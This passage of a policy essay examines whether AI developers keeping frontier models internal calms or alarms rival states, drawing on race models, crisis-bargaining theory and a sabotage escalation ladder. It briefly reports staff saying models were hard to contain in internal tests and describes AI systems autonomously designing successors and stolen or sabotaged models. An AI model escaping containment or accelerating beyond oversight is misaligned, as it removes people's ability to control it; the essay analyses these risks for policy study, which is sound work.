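# Keeping frontier AI models inside the developer: does hiding national AI progress calm rivals or alarm them?

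## What internal deployment is and whom it hides the frontier from

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios news article *AI employees sound alarm* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. They told her that many employees no longer thought the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

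Neither company confirmed to her that it plans to do this. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". So the report is decent evidence of what staff are arguing about, but much weaker evidence of what the companies will do. Still, developers already use their major models in-house before the public can, and the arrangement under debate would only extend that practice.

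Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, counting only systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. Kwon and Casper (2026) do the same in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and also separate internal deployment from development, the stage when a tool exists but does no work yet. The wider definition fits better here because foreign governments and the public still cannot examine a model that its developer uses internally and lends to a few outside partners. The hidden frontier is the gap between the strongest models in use inside developers and the strongest that outsiders can use or examine. Mills's sources describe the unreleased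 models as "far more powerful" than the public ones, but give no figure.

Releasing a model does not necessarily close that gap, since the public may get a different version from the one staff use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. They also describe internal systems that can read private code or launch training runs. Stix and colleagues are more careful about such permissions. They expect internal systems to have them but concede that no public evidence shows what access these systems have.

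### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the sequence. Anthropic trained the model on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then put it through post-training, the further rounds that shape how a model behaves. Signs of unusual strength appeared during training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, the company was worried enough to hold its first review of this kind, lasting 24 hours, before letting staff use the model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. An early version opened for internal use on 24 February 2026. In a later risk update, Anthropic said it was using the model heavily for coding, data generation and other work that the model does as an agent.

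The public knew nothing of this for thirty days, until Nolan (2026) revealed the model's existence in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished items, because its publishing software made uploads public unless a user changed the setting. When asked about the draft, the company confirmed that it was testing the model with "early access customers". It published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model, and said there that the model would not be generally released. A limited set of partners got access for defensive cybersecurity.

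In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners.

Outsiders normally first learn of a model when its developer chooses to announce it, but here a wrong setting revealed the model twelve days early. The developer's silence was short by industry standards. OpenAI had GPT-4 running internally for six months before release, according to Stix and colleagues, who could find only a handful of such cases on the public record.

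### Why a model stays inside

Developers ordinarily hold a model back for safety testing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says they usually spend months on testing, evaluation and refinement before release, and it views that part of the delay favourably. Cost gets less attention than it should, but a developer can hold a model back simply because it can't yet run it for millions of people at a price they would pay. The Decoder reported that in the leaked drafts Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

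Another reason to withhold a model is the risk of misuse. Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from public use largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. It also notes that its own safety policy did not require the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls this the first model since GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, that its developer at first withheld from public use entirely. Voice Engine may be an earlier case, since Stix and colleagues mention that OpenAI finished it in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Anthropic had a concrete list of things an attacker could do with Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to guard against harms it could not specify.

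Developers also worry that competitors would use access to their best models to catch up, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to restrict that access as the stakes rise. Secrecy may help against theft too. METR, which tests frontier models, acknowledges in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides a degree of "security through obscurity". This protection is partial at best, because well-informed thieves would want to steal unreleased models in particular.

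If a developer never releases a model, the most likely reason is its value for automated AI research, the use of AI models to design, train and test the next models. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, an illustrative figure not based on measurement. Some developers are openly pursuing automated research. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher.

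Some of these motives only justify delaying a release, because testing ends, serving costs fall, and defenders eventually patch the flaws that made a model dangerous. But the incentive to keep a model that speeds up research grows as the model improves. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growning number of systems will only ever be used inside the company. The main reason to release models is money, since a firm that depends on selling access has to fund its next model. One compromise in the November debate, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays it, would give outsiders the benefit of the strongest systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications while the full capabilities stay inside. Something like this has already happened. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood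 for more than 150 years, with the help of a research version of Claude that the company had not released, so outsiders could examine the proof without access to the model.

### The public, the government and the rival

A developer can hide a model from the public, its own government or rival states. A model hidden from one of these groups is known to another more often than discussions of secrecy suggest.

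Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and most people who read the system card in April learned of the tests only after they had finished. American policy has since made it more regular for the government to see models before the public does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a June 2026 executive order under which the US government would get a voluntary preview of certain models before any "trusted partner" does. Trusted partners get advanced models before the public, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has a key part in the testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies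 take part.

A government that receives voluntary previews can still be unaware of models a developer is using internally. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on the market generates signals such as user reports, press coverage and researchers' tests, while a model used only internally generates almost none, so regulators cannot reliably work out which internal systems exist. A preview timed to come before outside partners get access can also come well after staff have started using the model. Within a government, an intelligence agency may have tested a model that members of Congress know about only from the news. When the Axios story appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

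An undetected theft would be enough to leave a rival state knowing more about a developer's internal models than the developer's own government does. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained details of how its researchers design models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, so the breach shows that OpenAI was vulnerable but not that a state exploited the weakness. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that the real risk to American interests is the theft of internal models.

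Anything a developer tells the public also reaches every foreign intelligence service, without any need for spying. A confidential briefing to the developer's own government does not, unless somebody leaks it. Arguments about openness at home therefore quickly become arguments about foreign rivals.

### Silence as strategy and silence as habit

Nothing in the Mythos episode suggests that Anthropic had foreign governments in mind during those thirty days. It was testing with early customers, which it called "standard practice across the industry", and preparing an announcement. The concealment was a by-product of commerce, like the secrecy any company keeps before a launch. Under a policy of concealment, by contrast, a state, or a firm acting with one, hides a capability to keep a rival from knowing about it.

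An analyst in a rival capital sees a powerful model that nobody outside can examine, and has to guess whether the motive is strategic. Several facts would suggest that it is. RUSI notes that the threshold for which models fall under the American preview is classified. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Washington was keeping its rules for the reviews private, to the annoyance of smaller developers. American commentators also write about private companies' models as national assets, and AI Frontiers calls the hidden frontier "America's greatest technological advantage". A foreign reader might understandably take all this for a coordinated programme, but would be wrong about most of the silence so far.

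The mistake would matter because it would change what observers expect to happen next. A company that is quiet before a launch will normally sell the product in a few months, including to foreigners, whereas a state that is quiet about a capability may be saving it for use.

### Why a rival might act early

Fear of being overtaken caused wars long before AI. A state that sees an adversary gaining strength can wait and later face a stronger opponent on that opponent's terms, or it can act now and suffer the losses of a conflict while its odds are better. Once it expects to lose more by waiting than by acting, moving early starts to look sensible, even if it has no quarrel with the adversary's present behaviour.

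With AI, this becomes preventive pressure, meaning threats or acts by a rival, such as sanctions, sabotage or attack, intended to stop a lead before it becomes decisive. A lead is decisive if the leader could impose its will on rivals who fail to stop it in time. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed humans) could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantage or to deny it to someone else. Others propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) review this proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

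A rival will act to stop a lead only if it believes that the lead exists or is coming, that it will be decisive, and that it can still be stopped with consequences the rival can bear. Preventive pressure depends on these beliefs, so an imaginary lead can produce a great deal of it, while a real lead that nobody abroad believes in produces none. Concealment affects the first belief, but it's not obvious whether it strengthens or weakens it. A rival that sees no new model may conclude that none exists. But after the Mythos leak and the Axios report, any attentive government knows that American developers keep their best models in-house, and can no longer take the lack of an announcement to mean that there is no new model.

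Jack Clark, who has a stake in the question as a co-founder of Anthropic, encountered a version of this problem in research by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, an American policy institute. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) asks whether it is better to inform policymakers deeply about powerful AI or mostly to leave the subject alone and hope that the AI brings stability when it arrives. He doesn't think the case against keeping others in the dark is ironclad, though he writes that most people would immediately call doing so crazy.

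Some hold that hiding the true state of a country's AI makes a rival less likely to act to stop the leader, since governments do not take great risks over a lead they cannot see. Others hold that it alarms rivals, because a state that cannot measure a threat plans for the largest one the evidence allows, and that it sets up a dangerous surprise for later. A third group would rather end the concealment but disagrees about how much to disclose. Stix and colleagues would share details of internal systems with selected parties, including relevant government agencies, while METR holds that the public has a right to understand what developers are building.

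## The view that a hidden frontier keeps rivals from acting

The argument for concealment is that it denies rival leaders the evidence they need to justify acting. Before a government sabotages a data centre or threatens war over AI, the leaders who favour doing so have to convince their colleagues that the other country is close to a decisive lead and that waiting would be worse. If a model has been announced, they can cite test scores or a public demonstration. If it is unreleased, they may have only suspicion, and people who hold this view claim that governments rarely take such a large risk on suspicion alone.

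Research on arms programmes gives this view some support. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets noisy signals about another state's weapons programme. The programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. By the same logic, a rival could know that American developers keep unreleased models and not feel forced to act if it thought the dangerous stage was some way off.

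Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, also think that a nation is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. They describe a rival permanently behind the leader. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the rival has little reason to attack, since it can live with being behind. Its reason to attack is stronger if small increases in resources bring abrupt jumps in capability. Concealment therefore matters only if progress comes in jumps or the rival believes it will.

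*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticises deterrence by sabotage, argues that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A defender of concealment would see this as a reason to stay quiet, because an announcement might supply the missing threshold. The essay, however, treats the ambiguity as destabilising and predicts that each side will watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

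Delay helps the leader only if it uses the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that developers cannot currently fend off sabotage or a military strike by a well-resourced state, and that either could halt work at a data centre almost at once. On the concealment view, a leader this exposed should keep quiet until it has hardened its buildings and networks. The danger may even pass if the leader reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before it is attacked, since it could then presumably block the attack.

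A short period of secrecy gives a developer little time to improve its security, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the top-priority operations of powerful states. They doubt that a few months of fixes would get a company to level 4. Mythos Preview stayed out of public view for thirty days, which would have allowed very little improvement.

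Concealment also slows imitation. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of one that is on sale (distillation), but not on those of a model they can't access. Rivals who see a capability demonstrated also learn that it is possible, which can be enough to make them spend more on it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model of technology races in which a leader with a large lead can take safety precautions, and spying shrinks that lead and makes competitors more hostile.

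Much of this reasoning comes from writers who would reject the conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and object that the secrecy it encourages conflicts with public accountability. Developers might also like the argument because it would justify secrecy they want for other reasons. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide their system while using it for internal research, partly because they fear a public backlash.

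### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The formal support comes from models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

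A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

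If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team picks the same safety level, µ/(en) for n teams, capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it picks x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. The runner-up could overtake by setting its safety just more than Δ below s, for a payoff of about s − Δ, or it could let the leader win and get (1 − e)s. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e. A leader with a close competitor therefore takes almost no precautions, however capable it is.

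For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters less (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the row with high enmity, secrecy is safer than openness. When capabilities are private, a risky outcome requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, it requires only that the top two teams be close together. In the lower row, openness is safer. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this reversal, though they state without qualification in their abstract that danger grows with knowledge. They advise sharing more when capability and enmity are both low and restricting knowledge when either is higher.

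The column in which no team knows anything has little bearing on the hidden frontier, though it looks like the best argument for secrecy. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer that uses a frontier model every day knows a good deal about its own position and can choose whether rivals know it too.

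### When the result holds

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 both states have an equal chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. At m = 6, a state evenly matched with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent by giving up a quarter of its safety.

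Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and a capability ceiling of 1.44, the two are equally safe when decisiveness (m) is 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and even close competitors gain too little from cutting corners. Above it, competitors who know they are close drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high in the last stages of a race, or when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low in new fields.

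It is unclear which of these describes frontier AI. Pruet and colleagues report that more computing power has brought steady gains in performance, which suggests a race where effort produces results fairly reliably. They also say that nobody knows how much computing power the important thresholds will take, which suggests a less predictable race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype because governments that believe progress is certain may cut corners even if it isn't.

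The historical cases offered for this view are suggestive but thin. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw a close competitor and sped up a satellite programme that had been drifting. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 and set off no race. But the superpowers weren't racing South Africa for the bomb. Secrecy mainly helped it avoid isolation or retaliation, so the case supports the argument about preventive pressure better than it supports the model. The secrecy was also imperfect, as South Africa refused inspections and the United States became suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel.

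The American missile build-up of the late 1950s is evidence against this view. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and offered no proof, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented that race.

### How far the race models carry over to attack

Both models concern accidents caused by haste. Neither lets a state attack its rival, and Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside attacks meant to prevent a shift in power. Only the effect of information on effort carries over to this question. A rival that doesn't know it is close behind has less reason to hurry, and if haste makes it careless, its ignorance makes everyone a little safer.

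The models address accidents, and they may mislead if applied to the rival's fear of losing. In them, a large, visible gap makes the race safer because the state that is behind gives up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is not very capable similarly holds off using the dangerous technology until it catches up. But a state that is far behind and expects the leader to dominate it has the strongest motive to attack. The gap could therefore also make war more likely, so a leader trying to avoid both dangers can't rely on these models to decide whether to show it.

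The model's payoffs exclude this fear because enmity is capped at 1, where losing is exactly as bad as a disaster for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could be higher, for teams that would prefer a disaster to another team's triumph, but they don't analyse that case. A government ready to bomb data centres would be close to it. The model's "decisiveness" is how reliably the better performer finishes first, whereas a decisive lead concerns what the winner can then do to the loser.

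The models also take secrecy as given and make it symmetrical, so that either both states can see each other or neither can. In practice, secrecy is a developer's choice, and one side may sell its best models while the other keeps its own in-house. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and spying among the extensions still to be studied.

In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow most by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Later versions add the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. The sabotage result weakens the idea that a rival needs a visible trigger to act. If sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does, a rival has reason to begin without seeing any particular AI model, and concealment only makes the targets harder to find.

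### Why a strong state might pretend to be weak

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains why a strong state might hide its strength. Theories of crisis bargaining usually hold that such a state should prove its strength, because opponents concede more to an enemy they fear. In Slantchev's model, a state makes a demand of an opponent that doesn't know whether the state is strong or weak. The opponent can accept the demand or go to war, and it can buy extra arms before fighting. Those arms are worth their cost only against a strong state, so a strong state may gain by looking weak.

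A strong state that demands a lot reveals its strength, so an opponent that refuses will arm before fighting. If the strong state makes the modest demand a weak state would make, it gets worse terms, but an opponent that refuses will fight unprepared. In equilibrium, the strong state sometimes demands a lot and sometimes pretends to be weak. The parallel with AI is fairly direct, because a rival that underrates the leader's models won't pay for a crash programme or an expensive defence against them.

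In Slantchev's model, how often a strong state feigns weakness depends on what its opponent already believes. If p is the probability the opponent gives to facing a strong state, and q is the probability above which it would arm, the strong state feigns weakness with probability (1 − p)q / (p(1 − q)). Suppose the opponent arms above 40 per cent. The strong state then feigns weakness two times in three if the opponent starts at 50 per cent, but only one time in six if it starts at 80 per cent. Concealment works best on a rival that doesn't already expect strength, and few governments can still have such low expectations of American developers.

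Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to keep American forces from taking the North, yet it moved more than 300,000 troops into Korea in secret, while the American command estimated no more than about 70,000. The secrecy gave China a great advantage in battle, but it also led the United States to see no serious threat and launch the offensive China had hoped to prevent. Slantchev warns that a strong state that hides its strength can leave its opponent falsely optimistic, and false optimism is a common explanation of war. His model therefore supports the claim that a rival won't prepare for what it can't see. It gives much less support to the claim that secrecy keeps the peace, since an opponent that underrates the leader may press a dispute it would otherwise drop.

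### What the leader gives up

Korea shows the main drawback of concealment, which is that hidden strength can't deter anyone or win concessions. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but the machine deters nobody because it is secret. Real secret capabilities are harder to handle, because revealing them can ruin them. After a spy ring told the Soviets that American forces could track their missile submarines, the United States lost much of that ability for years. Rivals may also doubt a state that claims to have such a capability without revealing it.

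Green and Long suggest that governments ask how unusual a capability is and how easily an adversary could counter it. By that test, a developer whose model finds unknown software flaws has good reason to keep the specific flaws secret, since others would patch them. But rivals can't patch away a lead in automated AI research, and their available counters are to race, steal or attack. The test was designed for military capabilities that an opponent can neutralise by technical means, and it doesn't settle whether to reveal a lead that an opponent might try to destroy.

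Defenders of concealment have two reasonable replies. First, the leader already has deterrents that everyone can see. Nuclear weapons discourage a missile strike on a data centre whether or not a rival knows what is running inside it, though they do less to discourage covert sabotage. Second, a government can end its silence later but can't take back a disclosure, so a vulnerable leader should wait until its defences are ready. This second argument has some force, but it assumes that rivals will believe the leader when it finally speaks, and that the news won't cause the panic the leader was trying to avoid.

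The loss of bargaining power is less clear-cut than the loss of deterrence. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Meirowitz and Sartori on states that arm in private before they negotiate. These states prefer to hide their capabilities because doing so gets them better terms, even when it raises the risk of war. If that applies to AI, secrecy might strengthen the leader's hand in an ordinary negotiation but also make the negotiation more dangerous. This is the opposite of the tradeoff that defenders of concealment expect.

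Secrecy does the most damage to agreements about AI itself. One option Pruet and colleagues list for the leader is an agreement to preserve rough parity, but a rival can't judge parity with models it can't examine. Armstrong and colleagues, whose results favour keeping knowledge secret when enmity is high, concede in a footnote that such secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

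## The view that a hidden frontier alarms rivals

Opponents of concealment think a rival that cannot see the leader's models will fear them anyway, with no evidence to limit that fear. They can draw on three decades of formal work on why states fight, though its writers were thinking of armies and missiles.

### Why states that could settle still fight

War destroys things both sides value, so two states that agree on how a war would go should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and A would lose c₁ and B would lose c₂ by fighting. A prefers any share above p − c₁ to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c₂. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each, every split that gives A between 40 and 60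 per cent is better than war for both.

Private information can eliminate that range. If A has a secret reason to think it has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war, it will hold out for at least 65 per cent of what is in dispute. B doesn't know the secret, so it puts A's chances at 40 per cent and will concede no more than half. No split satisfies both, although each state reasons correctly from what it knows. With a hidden frontier, the secret is the model A's developers use in-house.

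A could tell B that it is strong, but B would have little reason to believe it, because a weak state would gain by making the same claim. In Fearon's bargaining model, when a state risks nothing by making a statement, the other side generally makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

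Rivals have the same reason to doubt reassurance, because a government would call its companies' unreleased models unremarkable whether or not they were. States can make themselves believed through costly acts such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that such acts can make war more likely. A government that proved its strength by attacking a real target with an unreleased model would be taking a similar risk.

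His clearest case of hidden strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once, but Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Most historians think Japan would have compromised, but Russia was so confident that it conceded almost nothing through 1903. Japan could not correct this mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a speech about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A state whose unreleased model can break into foreign networks has the same difficulty convincing rivals of its strength.

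The parallel is imperfect because in 1904 the side hiding its strength attacked, while the worry about AI is mainly that the side unable to see its rival's progress will attack.

### Why states keep each other guessing

Fearon takes the secrets as given, while *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains where they come from. In its models, two states begin with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain in a crisis. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on what each has built. Across a large class of such models, the states accept some risk of war to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength.

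If each side's level of arms were perfectly predictable, bargaining would succeed and nobody would ever use the weapons. But either state could then save money by secretly building less than expected while still collecting the settlement due to a stronger one. Its opponent would anticipate this and stop conceding to strength it could not check. Because this would happen at any predictable level of arms, some uncertainty remains.

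If this carries over to AI, better diplomacy won't necessarily end a rival's ignorance. So far, developers have mostly kept quiet about frontier models for commercial reasons, but a government that notices this silence helps it in negotiations has a reason to prolong it. This also makes openness harder to achieve, because two governments can agree that mutual visibility would be safer while each still gains by obscuring its own progress.

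### Why a rival might attack on suspicion

Preventive war can happen without secrets. Fearon traces it to a commitment problem, in an argument that assumes the states understand each other's motives perfectly. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it has good reason to promise concessions now and later. But nothing forces it to make the later ones once it is strong. The declining state sees this and fights while its odds are better.

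Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence. They think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader will not, or cannot, credibly commit not to dominate others. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also gives commitment problems more weight than private information in arguing that the approach to superintelligence carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war. This is a problem for the simplest argument for openness. Even a rival that could see the leader's progress perfectly would have good reason to attack if a decisive lead were approaching, so opponents of concealment need to show that hiding the lead makes war more likely.

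In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro study shifts in power that come from a decision to invest in arms rather than from economic growth. They argue that when everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When the investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the finished capability as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that anyone is building.

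An adversary can attack by mistake without panicking. If it never attacked without proof, the other state could safely build in secret, and would. If it attacked on every suspicion, the other state would stop building, and the adversary would be attacking a state that was doing nothing. Neither pattern can last, so the likely result is that the other state sometimes builds and the adversary sometimes attacks, in some cases when nothing is being built. When attacking has fewer downsides for the adversary, the threat deters more building, but the adversary also needs less suspicion to justify an attack, so a larger share of attacks will be mistakes.

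The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious example, since the United States acted against weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The case doesn't offer much support for openness either, because United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq for months beforehand and their presence did not stop the war.

Of the three theories, this one fits the hidden frontier best, because a lead in AI comes largely from spending decisions that a company can partly hide. But in this theory, transparency keeps the peace by stopping the leader from building, so a leader that intends to build regardless can't expect the same peace from disclosing its progress.

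### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a policy on this kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that states only have to recognise it.

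Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of the state that is behind. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, it can dominate everyone else. Either way, the state that is behind has reason to act early, and a leader that understands this holds back. The idea of stopping a weapon before it exists has precedents, and they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

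They set out the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Rung | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on developers' internal messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), quietly degrade training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Mount cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, delete code |
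| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI |

They want states to make this ladder clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also want states to build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks, because they think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer whose run goes badly may also suspect foreign sabotage when there was none, so each side may come to suspect the other.

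More destructive attacks on AI projects require less knowledge. To spoil one training run, a rival has to know which run matters, where it is taking place and how to reach it. To destroy a data centre, it needs little more than a location. Concealment therefore removes the milder options first, so a rival that is frightened enough to act but cannot tell which project to fear is left with the more destructive ones. This is probably the best practical argument against a hidden frontier.

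Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly for this reason. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, and that rivals would then not have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether an attack is justified. Inspectors could tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, which would lower the risk of indiscriminate sabotage. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

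Inspecting an AI developer is harder than photographing a missile field, because an inspector who learns enough to be satisfied may also learn how to copy the work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would read code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. They call the idea speculative. Both states would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspecting system.

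Hendrycks and colleagues treat attempts to make data centres invulnerable as a provocation. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, and they warn that "rumors alone can spark fears". To a rival that thinks in terms of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the quiet hardening that defenders of concealment recommend looks like a bid for dominance.

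### Why internal deployment strains the scheme

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government crash programme for superintelligence to be easy to detect, and picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could observe. The step they fear most is an intelligence recursion, which needs no such compound. They define it as fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors. Their example is one AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

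All of that is internal deployment, which a company could begin without announcing it, in data centres it already owns and on chips it had been using to serve customers. If recursive self-improvement sped up progress tenfold, about a month of secrecy, as long as the silence before the Mythos leak, could hide a lead equal to ten months of ordinary progress. The same secrecy would be harmless before a product launch. There is no sign that Anthropic was working at anything like that speed.

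Deterrence also requires the threatened government to be able to restrain its AI developers. A government that doesn't know what its companies run internally cannot rein them in when a rival threatens it, or truthfully deny the rival's suspicions. MAIM is a theory about states, but private developers have so far made most of the important decisions.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that others will tolerate. Rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time, or their threat of sabotage is empty. They have a large target to sabotage and a fair chance of early warning if dangerous capabilities require large new training runs, but may have neither if a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough.

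Barnett and Scher think breakout times may be very short once AI systems can automate AI research, even for a country with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. They add that it appears difficult to verify that a rival has deleted a model, and a company seems unlikely to volunteer to delete the tool that does its research.

### Whether rivals could see enough

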